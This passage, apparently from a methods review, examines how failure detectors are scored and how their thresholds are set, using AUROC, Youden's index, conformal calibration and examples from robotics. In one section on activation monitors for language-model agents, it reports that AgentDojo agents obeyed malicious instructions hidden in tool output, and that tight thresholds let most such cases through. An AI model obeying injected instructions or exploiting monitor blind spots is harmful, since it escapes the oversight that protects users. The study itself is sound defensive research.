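Baranovski illustrates the problem with a lender who scores ten loan applicants, five of whom will repay. If J_k is the value of J when the lender approves the top k of n applicants, and no two scores are equal, then

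AUROC = 1/2 + (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_{n−1})/n.

Two models rank the same ten loan applicants from best to worst, with R marking an applicant who repays and D one who defaults. Model A's order is R D R R R D R D D D, and model B's is R R R D D D R D R D. The J values add up to 3.0 for A and 2.2 for B, so the AUROCs are 0.80 and 0.72. But if the lender has money for only three loans, only J₃, the value when the top three applicants are accepted, matters. It is 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, because the lender would fund one defaulter using A and none using B. A has the higher AUROC because it ranks applicants better further down the list, where the lender makes no loans.

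### How good the best threshold can be

AUROC does put limits on the largest J that a detector can reach, written J* here. No threshold has a J above J*, so the ROC curve never rises above the line TPR = FPR + J*, and the TPR cannot exceed 1. The area under both lines is the unit square minus a right-angled triangle whose two short sides are 1 − J*. AUROC is therefore at most 1 − (1 − J*)²/2, which rearranges to

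J* ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)).

The upper limit requires a concave curve, meaning one whose slope never increases as the FPR grows. Such a curve lies on or above the two straight lines that join its best point to the corners (0,0) and (1,1). The area under those lines is (1 + J*)/2, so

J* ≤ 2·AUROC − 1.

Balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2, and on a concave ROC curve its maximum cannot exceed the AUROC. For such a curve with an AUROC of 0.92, J* is between 0.60 and 0.84, so the best balanced accuracy is between 0.80 and 0.92. With an AUROC of 0.99, the best balanced accuracy is between 0.93 and 0.99.

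If the curve is not concave, the upper limit on J* is the AUROC itself. Suppose 92% of failures score above every non-failure and the other 8% score below every non-failure. The AUROC is 0.92, and a threshold just below the high-scoring failures also gives a J of 0.92.

All of these limits apply to the best threshold. At a badly chosen one, the same detector can have a J close to zero.

### Three detectors with the same AUROC

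Suppose the scores of non-failures are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of failures with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The AUROC is then Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Different pairs of μ and σ can therefore give the same AUROC. The table compares three detectors, named after the spread of their failure scores. The "equal" detector is the one from the earlier example.

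| Failure scores | Mean | Standard deviation | AUROC | J* | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 20% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1.58 | 0.5 | 0.921 | 0.73 | 7% | 45% | 93% |
| Equal | 2.00 | 1 | 0.921 | 0.68 | 37% | 64% | 88% |
| Wide | 3.16 | 2 | 0.921 | 0.73 | 66% | 78% | 88% |

At an FPR of 1%, a detector raises 99 false alarms in 10,000 cases with 100 failures. The narrow detector catches 7 of those failures, the equal one 37 and the wide one 66. All three have a threshold of 2.33 because their successes have the same scores. The narrow detector's failures cluster around 1.58, so nearly all of them have moderately high scores but few exceed 2.33. Many of the wide detector's failures score well above the threshold, but some have scores typical of successes.

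Those hidden failures make the wide detector the worst choice when a team needs to catch almost all of them. At a TPR of 95%, the FPR is 22% for the narrow detector, 36% for the equal one and 55% for the wide one.

The narrow and wide detectors have the same AUROC and the same J* because they are mirror images, with the roles of failures and non-failures swapped and the scores rescaled. Reporting J* alongside the AUROC would therefore not distinguish them, even though their Youden thresholds lead to different errors. The narrow detector has a TPR of 93% and an FPR of 20% at its threshold, while the wide detector has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 7%.

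Unequal spreads also make the ROC curve non-concave at one end. On the narrow detector, failure becomes less likely as the score rises above 2.11, because the non-failures have the longer upper tail. This affects the curve below an FPR of about 1.8%, where a team that wanted few interruptions would operate. Raising the threshold there makes a larger share of the alarms false. On the wide detector, the same fault does little harm because it occurs at the other end, where the FPR exceeds 85%. *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019) reports that measured ROC curves quite commonly fall below the diagonal near 0 or 1 in practice.

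### Text detectors on unfamiliar material

Detectors of AI-written text give a real example of the same gap. They score how likely a text is to be machine-written, so machine-written texts correspond to failures, and a false positive is a human-written text wrongly flagged. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained the language model RoBERTa on one collection at a time and tested it on the others. The collections were IntelLabs (peer reviews), FAID (academic writing), and MAGE and MIRAGE (both mixed).

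When the training and test texts came from the same collection, AUROC was at least 0.976 and the TPR at 1% FPR was between 78% and 99.9%. The table shows the eight pairs of different collections with an AUROC above 0.75.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | IntelLabs | 0.995 | 89.1% |
| FAID | IntelLabs | 0.949 | 83.2% |
| MAGE | IntelLabs | 0.931 | 52.9% |
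| MIRAGE | FAID | 0.920 | 4.2% |
| FAID | MIRAGE | 0.828 | 37.5% |
| MAGE | MIRAGE | 0.787 | 24.2% |
| IntelLabs | FAID | 0.785 | 34.0% |
| IntelLabs | MIRAGE | 0.752 | 26.2% |

At 1% FPR, the detector with an AUROC of 0.931 caught over half of the machine-written texts, but the one with a similar AUROC of 0.920 caught only 4.2%. Another detector tested on the same dataset, FAID, had a lower AUROC of 0.785 but caught eight times as many texts as the 0.920 detector. If the scores for human and machine-written texts were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.920 would give a TPR of about 37% at this FPR. The measured 4.2% is closer to the narrow detector's 7%.

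In another test, Shen and colleagues trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten subject areas and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for every area. AUROC averaged 0.934, but the detectors gave 3,019 of the 5,000 human-written texts (60.4%) a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written. Even a threshold as high as 0.95 would therefore have misclassified most of the human-written texts. AUROC stayed high because the machine-written texts mostly scored higher still.

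Shen and colleagues then adapted the detectors using ten labelled texts of each kind from the new area, and combined the adapted and original versions. This raised the average AUROC by only 0.013, to 0.947, but raised the average TPR at 1% FPR from 58.8% to 69.0%. A developer who looked only at AUROC would have seen little reason to make these changes. On a fifth collection, of human and ChatGPT answers, adaptation without the combining step raised the average AUROC from 0.988 to 0.989 but lowered the average TPR at 1% FPR from 89.6% to 86.0%.

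### Hand's objection

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, raises a more basic objection to using AUROC to compare detectors. Hand considers users who disagree about how bad each type of error is and who each pick the threshold with the lowest expected loss. Averaging their losses would be a sensible way to grade a detector before anyone knows who will use it. Hand shows that AUROC amounts to such an average, but the mix of users depends on the detector being tested.

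The cost-based threshold is a failure probability of A/(A + M), where M is the cost of a miss and A is the cost of a false alarm, so each threshold corresponds to a cost ratio. AUROC weights thresholds by how many cases score near them, which means the weight it gives each cost ratio depends on the detector. Suppose 1% of cases fail. For the equal detector, with an AUROC of 0.921, 43% of the weight falls on users who think a miss is more than 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. For a weaker detector whose group means are only one standard deviation apart, with an AUROC of 0.760, those users get 3.5% of the weight. But switching detectors does not change how much harm a miss does, which depends on the task. Hand likens comparing detectors by AUROC to comparing two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights.

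Hand also discusses the older problem that AUROC can mislead when two ROC curves cross. Developers often improve a detector in small steps, so they tend to compare similar curves, which are likely to cross. He cites a 1998 comparison by Provost and colleagues, in which only one of ten datasets had a classifier that was at least as good as its rivals at every threshold. He doesn't recommend replacing AUROC with J*, because he thinks the cost ratio J* implies is chosen for convenience and is almost certainly inappropriate.

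Hand's alternative, the H-measure, averages the minimum cost over a distribution of cost ratios that is the same for every detector. *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) gives this distribution as Beta(2,2) on one error's share of the total M + A, which peaks where the two errors are equally bad. It suits rare and serious failures poorly, since only 2.3% of the weight falls on cases where a miss is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm. Hand advises researchers who have their own view of the costs to use that view and to report the standard H-measure as well. Over the next decade, users raised questions about the H-measure, including the choice of weights, and Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) set out to answer them.

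Flach and colleagues defend AUROC on two grounds. As a measure of ranking, it means the same thing for every detector, and Hand's criticism does not touch that reading. They also reject the assumption that users always find the best threshold, since some do not know how to look for it, and a threshold that is best on validation data may not be best on test data. If the threshold is instead the score of a randomly chosen case, and every split of the total cost between the two errors is equally likely, the expected cost is

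2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + (π² + (1 − π)²)/2,

where π is the base rate and the costs of the two errors add up to 2. The average over users no longer depends on the detector, so the comparison is fair.

The second defence is mathematically sound but relies on a strange way of running a detector. At a base rate of 1%, the formula gives an expected loss of 0.500 for a detector that ranks at random and 0.490 for one that ranks perfectly. Good ranking hardly helps because each threshold is the score of a randomly chosen case, which is usually a non-failure, so most thresholds flag many other non-failures. The objection about imperfect thresholds is a good reason to test a detector at the threshold its users will apply, which AUROC does not do.

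### When to use AUROC, and what to use instead

AUROC is the right summary when only the ranking of cases matters. For example, reviewers may work through a list from the riskiest case down without knowing how far they will get, or developers may need to choose between candidate signals before anyone has decided how serious each type of error is or what false-alarm rate is tolerable. If one detector's ROC curve lies above another's throughout, the detector with the higher AUROC also has the higher true-positive rate at every FPR. Comparing the curves shows whether this is the case.

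AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is also useful for comparing detectors across systems that fail at different rates. *SAFECAST* (2026) tests failure detection on two robot policies, π₀ and OpenVLA, which failed in 35.7% and 71.1% of rollouts on the same set of tasks. If a detector's scores within each class had the same distribution on both policies, its AUROC would be the same on both, but its precision would be higher on OpenVLA.

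Partial AUROC averages the true positive rate over only the FPRs that a user might accept. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, compute it for robot failure detectors over FPRs from 0 to 40%, because they consider a detector that interrupts more than 40% of successful rollouts impractical. They divide the area by 0.4, so a perfect detector scores 100%. They count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes by the time the failure becomes apparent. On a real robot doing a task absent from training, the best detector scored 25.8%. Alarms unrelated to failure would score about 20% if all of them came in time, so the best detector did only slightly better than chance.

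An FPR range of 0 to 40% is still very wide for a team that can tolerate only a few false alarms. The narrow, equal and wide detectors score 80%, 82% and 85% over that range, but 22%, 48% and 71% over a range of 0 to 5%. The wider range therefore hides most of the difference between them at low FPRs. The choice of range matters as much as the choice of measure, and it should be based on how many false alarms the users can accept.

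The TPR at a fixed FPR is the most direct of these measures. It measures the share of failures a detector catches within a team's false-alarm limit, and it is easy to explain to people who have never seen an ROC curve. However, it depends on very few cases. In the tests on MAGE's ten subject areas, each area had 500 human-written texts, so an FPR of 1% allowed five false positives, and the scores of a handful of unusual texts determined the threshold. Partial AUROC over a narrow FPR range is less sensitive to any one of those texts, though it also relies on the highest-scoring non-failures.

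A TPR read off the test data's own ROC curve also uses a threshold chosen from those data. A frozen threshold may produce a very different FPR on new data, even if the detector still ranks cases equally well. For a detector about to be deployed, the TPR and FPR at the frozen threshold are more informative, along with the numbers of failures and non-failures used to calculate them.

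## How precisely a calibration split fixes a threshold

A frozen threshold can miss its target even if nothing has changed since calibration, because the calibration split is only a sample. Another split from the same system would give a different threshold, and the size of the difference depends on the rule. Youden's threshold is at the top of a curve that is nearly flat there, so its estimate improves more slowly with extra data than that of a fixed-FPR threshold, which is a percentile of the non-failure scores.

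### The flat top of J

The detector in the worked example has its largest J, 0.683, at a threshold of 1. J is still 0.661 at thresholds of 0.7 and 1.3, but the FPR is 24% at 0.7 and 10% at 1.3. Among 10,000 cases with 100 failures, a threshold of 0.7 would produce 2,395 false alarms and a threshold of 1.3 would produce 958. If the calibration split is too small to detect a difference of 0.02 in J, we cannot reliably use J to choose between these thresholds.

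A rough calculation shows how slowly more data help. Suppose the sample has n failures and n non-failures. At a small distance d from the best threshold, the true J is lower by about 0.24d². The sample's estimate of that difference depends only on the cases that score between the two thresholds. There are about 0.48nd of them, and each moves J up or down by 1/n, so the estimate has a random error of about √(0.48d/n). The sample can easily favour the wrong threshold as long as this error is at least as large as the true loss. The two are equal when

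d = (8.3/n)^(1/3).

The error in the threshold therefore shrinks with the cube root of the sample size (cube-root convergence), so halving it takes eight times as many cases. The error in a percentile shrinks with the square root, so halving it takes four times as many.

The next table compares Youden's rule with a 5% FPR limit on the worked detector, using large-sample approximations. Each error is a standard deviation across possible calibration splits.

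| Cases of each kind | Youden: error in threshold | Youden: error in FPR | Youden: average loss of J | 5% limit: error in threshold | 5% limit: error in FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 6.8 points | 0.019 | 0.30 | 3.1 points |
| 400 | 0.14 | 3.4 points | 0.005 | 0.11 | 1.1 points |
| 3,200 | 0.07 | 1.7 points | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.4 points |

With 50 failures and 50 non-failures, the two thresholds are about equally uncertain. But the FPR is twice as uncertain under Youden's rule, because non-failures are denser around its threshold of 1 than around the other threshold of 1.64. This instability lowers J by only 0.019 on average, so it does little harm if a high J is the only goal. It matters more to anyone who has to plan for a certain number of false alarms.

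The simulations Unal used to test the index of union fit this theory well. Each setting had 1,000 samples, with 50, 100 or 200 cases per group and normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. For two of the four detectors, the group means were 1.68 and 2.56 apart, and the separation in the worked example lies between these values. With 50 cases per group, the typical (root-mean-square) error of Youden's threshold was 0.29 for the first detector and 0.26 for the second. Across all four detectors, quadrupling the sample size cut the mean squared error to between 37% and 49% of its starting value. The expected figure is 40% under cube-root convergence and 25% under the square-root rule.

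Unal also calculated bootstrap intervals by redrawing cases from the sample 200 times and recomputing the threshold each time. For the detector with means 1.68 apart, the 95% interval averaged 1.08 wide with 50 cases per group. An interval of that width centred on the true threshold of 0.84 covers FPRs from 8% to 38%.

The index of union gave much steadier thresholds than Youden's rule on weak detectors. With 50 cases per group and an AUROC of about 0.64, its typical error was 0.14, compared with 0.49 for Youden's rule, although both rules have the same true threshold in this setting, about 0.25. On this detector, the index matches J for thresholds between 0.15 and 0.36, and outside that range it penalises any further imbalance between sensitivity and specificity. The penalty steadies the rule by confining the search to a narrow window, which is centred on Youden's threshold here because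 the two score distributions have the same shape.

### Fitting a model to the scores

Another way to steady the threshold is to fit a smooth distribution to each group and maximise J on the fitted curves. If the model is right, the threshold's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. De Paula and colleagues prove this for a family of skewed and heavy-tailed distributions and give a formula for the variance. The formula's denominator contains the slope, at the threshold, of the equation that defines the threshold. For Youden's rule, this slope is the rate at which the difference between the two densities changes. When the peak of J is flat, the slope is small and the variance is large. De Paula and colleagues recommend checking the slope before reporting a threshold.

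Even with the right model, Youden's threshold varies widely between samples when the detector is weak. Ghosal (2025), in *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation*, simulated 1,000 datasets with 100 cases per group and fitted a normal distribution to each group. When the means were 2.5 standard deviations apart, the interquartile range of the Youden thresholds was 0.100, about the same as for the other rules. When the means were only 0.2 standard deviations apart, it was 0.646 for Youden's rule, against 0.107 to 0.124 for the index of union, the closest-point rule and the product rule. The choice of rule therefore affects stability mainly when the detector barely separates the two groups.

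More data may not help much if the threshold is estimated by assuming the wrong distribution. Klotsche, Ferger and colleagues (2009), in *A novel nonparametric approach for estimating cut-offs in continuous risk indicators*, compared a normal fit with kernel smoothing, which averages nearby cases without assuming a particular shape. On normal data with a J of 0.4, going from 80 cases to 400 cut the typical error from 0.096 to 0.041 for the normal fit and from 0.153 to 0.080 for the kernel method. On one of their mixed distributions, the normal fit's error fell only from 0.317 to 0.263, because its average error stayed near −0.25 at every sample size. The kernel method's error fell from 0.365 to 0.213, so it was less accurate than the normal fit with 80 cases but more accurate with 400.

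Klotsche and colleagues propose a third estimator whose error can shrink in proportion to 1/n, much faster than either rate above, but only if the risk of disease jumps at the threshold. On the smooth normal data, its error was 0.188 with 80 cases and 0.125 with 400, worse than both alternatives. The risk of failure usually rises gradually with a failure detector's score, so the faster rate is unlikely to apply.

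Neither simulation is a good guide to Youden's rule without smoothing. When the groups have equal spread, Ghosal's unsmoothed thresholds have a spread of about 0.1 for every rule, however weak the detector. This conflicts with both Unal's results and the theory. Klotsche and colleagues' unsmoothed thresholds are too high by nearly 0.5 on normally distributed data with a J of 0.4, even with 400 cases.

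### Scoring a threshold on the data that chose it

The optimism from choosing and scoring a threshold on the same cases is easiest to calculate for a useless detector. Its true J is zero at every threshold, but the largest J in a sample of n failures and n non-failures averages

(4ⁿ/C(2n, n) − 1)/(2n),

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n cases from 2n. This is 0.23 for 10 cases of each kind, 0.12 for 50 and 0.04 for 500. With 50 of each, then, a detector that knows nothing would appear to have a balanced accuracy of 0.56.

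For the worked detector with 50 cases of each kind, a large-sample calculation gives an average J of about 0.74 in the calibration split. The average true J at the chosen threshold is about 0.66, so the split overstates the detector's J by roughly 0.08.

*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this optimism on real data. The questionnaire gives a score from 0 to 27, and the best cutoff in the full population was 8 or higher. In resampled studies of 100 people, the best cutoff ranged from 2 to 21, and the measured sensitivity was 6.4 percentage points too high on average. With 1,000 people, the best cutoff still ranged from 5 to 11, but the excess fell to 1.8 points. Specificity stayed within 1 point of the true value throughout. When the resampled studies all used the cutoff of 8, their average sensitivity and specificity matched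 the population's. A small test set therefore still gives unbiased estimates if it wasn't used to choose the threshold.

### The true FPR of a fixed-FPR threshold

For fixed-FPR rules, probability theory gives an exact answer that is the same for every detector. Suppose a calibration split has n non-failures, drawn independently, and the threshold is their k-th highest score. For any non-failure, consider the share of all non-failures that score higher. If scores never tie, this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The true FPR of the threshold is that share for the k-th highest scorer, so it is the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. Its distribution is

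Beta(k, n + 1 − k),

which has a mean of k/(n + 1). The true FPR exceeds a value x when fewer than k of the n random numbers fall below x. For the highest score, where k = 1, the probability of this is

(1 − x)ⁿ.

The shape of the score distribution has dropped out entirely.

### A surgical robot calibrated on 19 rollouts

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) set thresholds with a split of this kind in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. Their detector learns from successful demonstrations to predict how the camera image should change over a few steps, given the robot's commands, and its score measures how far the actual image departs from the prediction. They tested it on two simulated tasks (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post) and two on a physical surgical robot (pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt).

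The threshold for each task and camera was the highest score reached in any of 19 successful rollouts. The expected FPR is 1/20, or 5%. But the chance that the true FPR exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%, and there is a 5% chance that it exceeds 14.6%. There is also a 17% chance that it is under 1%. Since each task has its own 19 rollouts, the chance that at least one of the four thresholds for a given camera has a true FPR above 10% is 44%.

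The test used 20 further successful rollouts per task. With the wrist camera, the detector raised false alarms in two of the 80, both on the ring task, and with the fixed camera it raised none. Two false alarms in 20 are weak evidence that the ring task's threshold is faulty. At least two occur whenever the two highest scores among the 19 calibration rollouts and 20 test rollouts both belong to the test set, which happens by chance with probability 20/39 × 19/38, or 26%. Huang and colleagues also trained the model four times with different random seeds. The wrist camera's false-alarm rate averaged 4.7% over those runs, close to the expected 5%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points.

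This uncertainty matters less when failures score far above successes. The wrist-camera detector caught 95.6% of 320 failed rollouts with its original thresholds. When Huang and colleagues reset the thresholds using the test successes, allowing 5% false alarms on each task, it caught 96.9%. For another detector, based on how varied the robot's planned actions were, the same change raised the share from 29.4% to 54.1%. That detector's original thresholds had caused no false alarms in 80 successes, so they were probably higher than necessary. Some of the gain also comes from fitting the new thresholds to those same 80 rollouts.

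### Average and high-confidence guarantees

Huang and colleagues used split conformal prediction. Given N successful rollouts and a false-alarm limit α, this method sorts the rollouts' scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For N = 19 and α = 0.05, that is the nineteenth score, which is the highest. A new success from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with the others, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding this threshold.

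This guarantee is an average over both the new rollout and the calibration split. If 1,000 hospitals each calibrated the same robot on 19 rollouts of their own, their average FPR would be 5%, but about 135 of them would have an FPR above 10% until they recalibrated. Agia proves the same kind of average guarantee for STAC, the robot monitor described earlier.

Agia et al. and Römer et al. both use only 10 successful rollouts for a real-robot task. With so few, even a threshold set at the highest score gives an average FPR of 1/11, or 9.1%, and a 35% chance that the true FPR exceeds 10%. The conformal rule has no finite threshold for a 5% limit, because it would need an eleventh score and there are only ten.

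A high-confidence guarantee limits the chance that a particular split produces a bad threshold. If the team uses the maximum and wants 95% confidence that the true FPR is at most α, it needs (1 − α)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ log(0.05)/log(1 − α).

That is 29 non-failures for a limit of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. Setting the threshold at a lower score requires more:

| Threshold | FPR at most 10% | FPR at most 5% | FPR at most 1% |
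|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| Second highest | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| Third highest | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The extra confidence means the detector catches fewer failures. With 59 non-failures, the certified threshold for a 5% limit has an average FPR of 1.7%. At that FPR the worked detector catches 45% of failures, compared with 64% at an FPR of 5%. With 372 non-failures, the twelfth-highest score qualifies as the threshold. Its average FPR is 3.2%, and at that rate the detector catches about 56% of failures. More calibration data therefore help even after a team has enough for a certificate, because the team can then lower the threshold. The same formula applies to failures with the roles reversed. A threshold just below the lowest of 29 failure scores has a TPR of at least 90%, with 95% confidence.

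An average guarantee is reasonable for a large fleet whose units are each calibrated separately, since the high and low FPRs balance out. A single system that will run for months on one threshold needs the high-confidence guarantee, which rests on the stronger assumption that the rollouts are independent. The average guarantee requires only that their order carries no information.

Very low FPR limits require many non-failures, such as 598 for a limit of 0.5%. The alternative is to model the upper tail of the scores and extrapolate. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* compares ten methods of setting cutoffs for antibody tests, with target specificities of 95% and 99.5%. Extrapolation can use a smaller sample, but the threshold's FPR then depends on whether the tail has the assumed shape, and the sample contains few cases for checking that.

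### Monitors for language-model agents

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) used high-confidence thresholds on monitors that compute a score from a language model's activations, the numbers the network produces internally as it processes text. The study covers four settings. In MUP, the monitor identifies high-stakes prompts. In LASR, it predicts whether a model will refuse a request. AgentDojo tests whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. In ST-WebAgentBench, a browser agent works in customer-management software, and the monitor predicts whether it will fail at its task.

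For each false-alarm limit, Gao sets the threshold at the lowest calibration score that keeps the FPR within the limit with 95% confidence. The monitor raises an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold, which keeps the guarantee valid when scores tie. If even the highest calibration score doesn't qualify, the monitor abstains and never raises an alarm. The table shows the main activation monitor in each setting, with the negatives Gao used for calibration (cases without the event the monitor should detect).

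| Setting | AUROC | Calibration negatives | Limit | Threshold | Test FPR | Test TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUP | 0.945 | 69 | 5% | highest | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| | | | 10% | 3rd highest | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| LASR | 0.934 | 372 | 5% | 12th highest | 1.8% | 71.9% |
| | | | 10% | 28th highest | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 0.803 | 100 | 5% | 2nd highest | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| | | | 10% | 5th highest | 18.7% | 52.6% |
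| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.874 | 23 | 5% or 10% | none | – | – |

ST-WebAgentBench had too little calibration data. With 23 negatives, setting the threshold at the highest negative score gives only 91% confidence that the FPR is at most 10%, and 69% confidence that it is at most 5%. Gao points out that abstaining produces zero false alarms, and that this should not count as a success.

The MUP and LASR monitors had enough data and kept their FPRs within the limits, but they missed too many positives. Before looking at these results, Gao had required a TPR of at least 80% at both limits. Adding information from the visible text raised the MUP monitor's TPR to 64.2% and 74.2%, still below the requirement. On LASR, an uncertified threshold for the 10% limit reached a TPR of 81.3%, but its FPR was 11.4%. Of the 969 LASR test requests, 207 also appear in the training data. On the 762 unseen requests,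 the combined monitor's TPR was 70.7% at the 5% limit and 77.4% at the 10% limit, so the overlap does not explain the results.

Gao also tried training the LASR monitor specifically for FPRs below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This was an exploratory test on data Gao had already examined. A version trained for the 5% limit had a lower TPR than the original, 57.4% compared with 71.9%.

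In AgentDojo, the agent attempted each case ten times, and Gao used the highest score among its safe attempts as the case's single calibration value. Attempts at the same case resemble one another, so counting them separately would have made the sample look much larger than it was. The resulting thresholds apply to sets of ten attempts and would need resetting for an agent that attempts each case only once.

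At the 10% limit, the threshold was the fifth highest of 100 calibration values. Its expected FPR is 5/101, or about 5%, with a 95% upper bound of 8.9%. In the test, the monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.67%. Gao asked whether an unlucky threshold could explain this. If the calibration and test cases come from the same distribution, the number of false alarms follows a beta-binomial distribution, which accounts for chance in both the threshold and the test. Under that assumption, the probability of 14 or more false alarms is 0.0017.

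Ranking all 175 values together shows more simply why this is so unlikely. Fourteen test values can exceed the fifth-highest calibration value only if at least 14 of the top 18 values come from the test set. Since the test set makes up 43% of all values, the expected number of test values in the top 18 is about eight.

Gao concludes that the calibration and test cases came from different distributions, and bad luck is a poor explanation. But the probability of 0.0017 is probably too small, because the calculation treats the cases as independent. They came from four suites of tools, and alarms can cluster within a suite. For example, at the 5% limit, a monitor that used only visible text raised two false alarms, both in the Slack suite, where its FPR was 14.3% compared with 2.7% overall. If the 14 false alarms were similarly concentrated, they are weaker evidence than 14 independent alarms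 would be.

The 5% threshold on the same monitor caused no false alarms. All 14 false alarms at the looser threshold scored between the second- and fifth-highest calibration values, so the excess was confined to a narrow band of scores just below the 5% threshold. A team that had tested only the 5% threshold would have seen no sign of a change, and would have caught only 2 of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the malicious instructions. A secondary version of the monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, caught none, despite an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts.

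Gao then recalibrated the monitors using only one of the ten attempts from each case, repeating this for each attempt. Only four of the ten datasets had the 59 negatives needed for a 5% limit. All ten had enough for a 10% limit, but the text-only monitor's TPR then ranged from 4.8% to 94.4%, so a developer who had run each case only once could have reported either extreme. Small test sets contributed to that range. The first attempt, for example, left only 14 unsafe cases to detect.

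## Comparisons of threshold rules on the same detector

To compare two threshold rules, researchers can apply both to the same scores from one calibration split, freeze the thresholds and test them on the same new cases. Any difference in the results then comes from the rules. Medical researchers have long compared rules on shared scores. The study of mental-health questionnaires mentioned earlier compared five rules this way, using another questionnaire as the reference. Zhang and colleagues tested frozen thresholds on EqC, their robot failure detector, comparing Youden's rule with a 10% limit on the FPR.

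### Two thresholds for one robot detector

EqC computes its score from how the robot's policy generates movements. The policy turns random noise into a short sequence of movements in ten steps. Each step is meant to increase a learned quantity called energy, and training on expert demonstrations determines how the energy should rise. The score is the average mismatch between the actual and expected rise. A high score suggests that the robot is in a situation its training covered poorly.

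The rollouts come from LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks, and LIBERO-Plus, which repeats the tasks with changes such as a moved camera or reworded instructions. Of these rollouts, 1,203 were used for calibration and about 10,800 for testing. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison for every m from 3 to 13, where m is the number of consecutive threshold crossings needed for an alarm. The table gives their test results in percent, with J calculated as TPR minus FPR.

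| m | AUROC | 10% limit: TPR / FPR | Accuracy | J | Youden: TPR / FPR | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.888 | 69.5 / 9.1 | 84.6 | 60.4 | 78.1 / 14.9 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| 4 | 0.895 | 70.8 / 8.9 | 85.1 | 61.9 | 82.4 / 20.0 | 80.7 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 0.901 | 70.7 / 7.9 | 85.8 | 62.8 | 82.1 / 17.5 | 82.4 | 64.6 |
| 6 | 0.907 | 74.7 / 9.0 | 86.2 | 65.7 | 79.4 / 13.0 | 84.7 | 66.4 |
| 7 | 0.912 | 74.8 / 9.1 | 86.1 | 65.7 | 85.3 / 20.2 | 81.4 | 65.1 |
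| 8 | 0.915 | 76.1 / 9.3 | 86.3 | 66.8 | 81.9 / 14.5 | 84.4 | 67.4 |
| 9 | 0.918 | 76.7 / 8.9 | 86.9 | 67.8 | 83.8 / 15.5 | 84.3 | 68.3 |
| 10 | 0.922 | 77.7 / 8.9 | 87.1 | 68.8 | 84.0 / 14.7 | 85.0 | 69.3 |
| 11 | 0.924 | 77.9 / 8.5 | 87.5 | 69.4 | 82.1 / 11.8 | 86.4 | 70.3 |
| 12 | 0.927 | 78.4 / 8.4 | 87.6 | 70.0 | 87.5 / 18.3 | 83.4 | 69.2 |
| 13 | 0.930 | 78.9 / 9.0 | 87.4 | 69.9 | 85.5 / 14.5 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

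Youden's rule caught more failures than the 10% FPR limit at every m, but it also stopped more successful rollouts and had lower accuracy. Its FPR ranged from 11.8% to 20.2%, compared with 7.9% to 9.3% under the 10% limit. An operator using Youden's rule could not have known in advance whether it would needlessly stop about one in eight successful rollouts or one in five.

In return, Youden's rule gained little in J, the measure it maximizes. Its J on the test rollouts was 0.7 percentage points higher on average, but it was 0.6 points lower at m = 7 and 0.8 points lower at m = 12. Those two deficits could be chance, since the standard error of such a difference is about 0.6 points on this test set. The drop in accuracy at m = 12, from 87.6% to 83.4%, is far too large to be chance.

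The eleven rows share the same rollouts and the same split, so they are not independent experiments. A different calibration split might have given Youden's rule an FPR of 12% at m = 12 and 18% at m = 11. Repeating the comparison over many random splits would show how often each rule does better, and would require only computing time.

### How much worse a miss has to be

Accuracy counts a miss and a needless stop as equally bad, so a fair comparison also needs the base rate of failures, π. Accuracy equals π·TPR + (1 − π)·(1 − FPR), and the reported figures for m = 11 give a π of about 29%. The policy's success rates agree with this estimate. The policy succeeded in 94.3% of 2,000 LIBERO rollouts and 65.8% of 10,030 LIBERO-Plus rollouts, so 29.5% of all rollouts failed. The test set therefore had about 3,190 failures and 7,630 successes.

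Switching from the 10% limit to Youden's rule at m = 11 catches about 134 more failures and stops about 252 more successful rollouts. Youden's threshold is better if a miss is more than 1.9 times as bad as a needless stop. At m = 12, it catches about 291 more failures and stops about 756 more successful rollouts, which raises the break-even ratio to 2.6. Across all eleven values of m, this ratio lies between 1.6 and 2.6.

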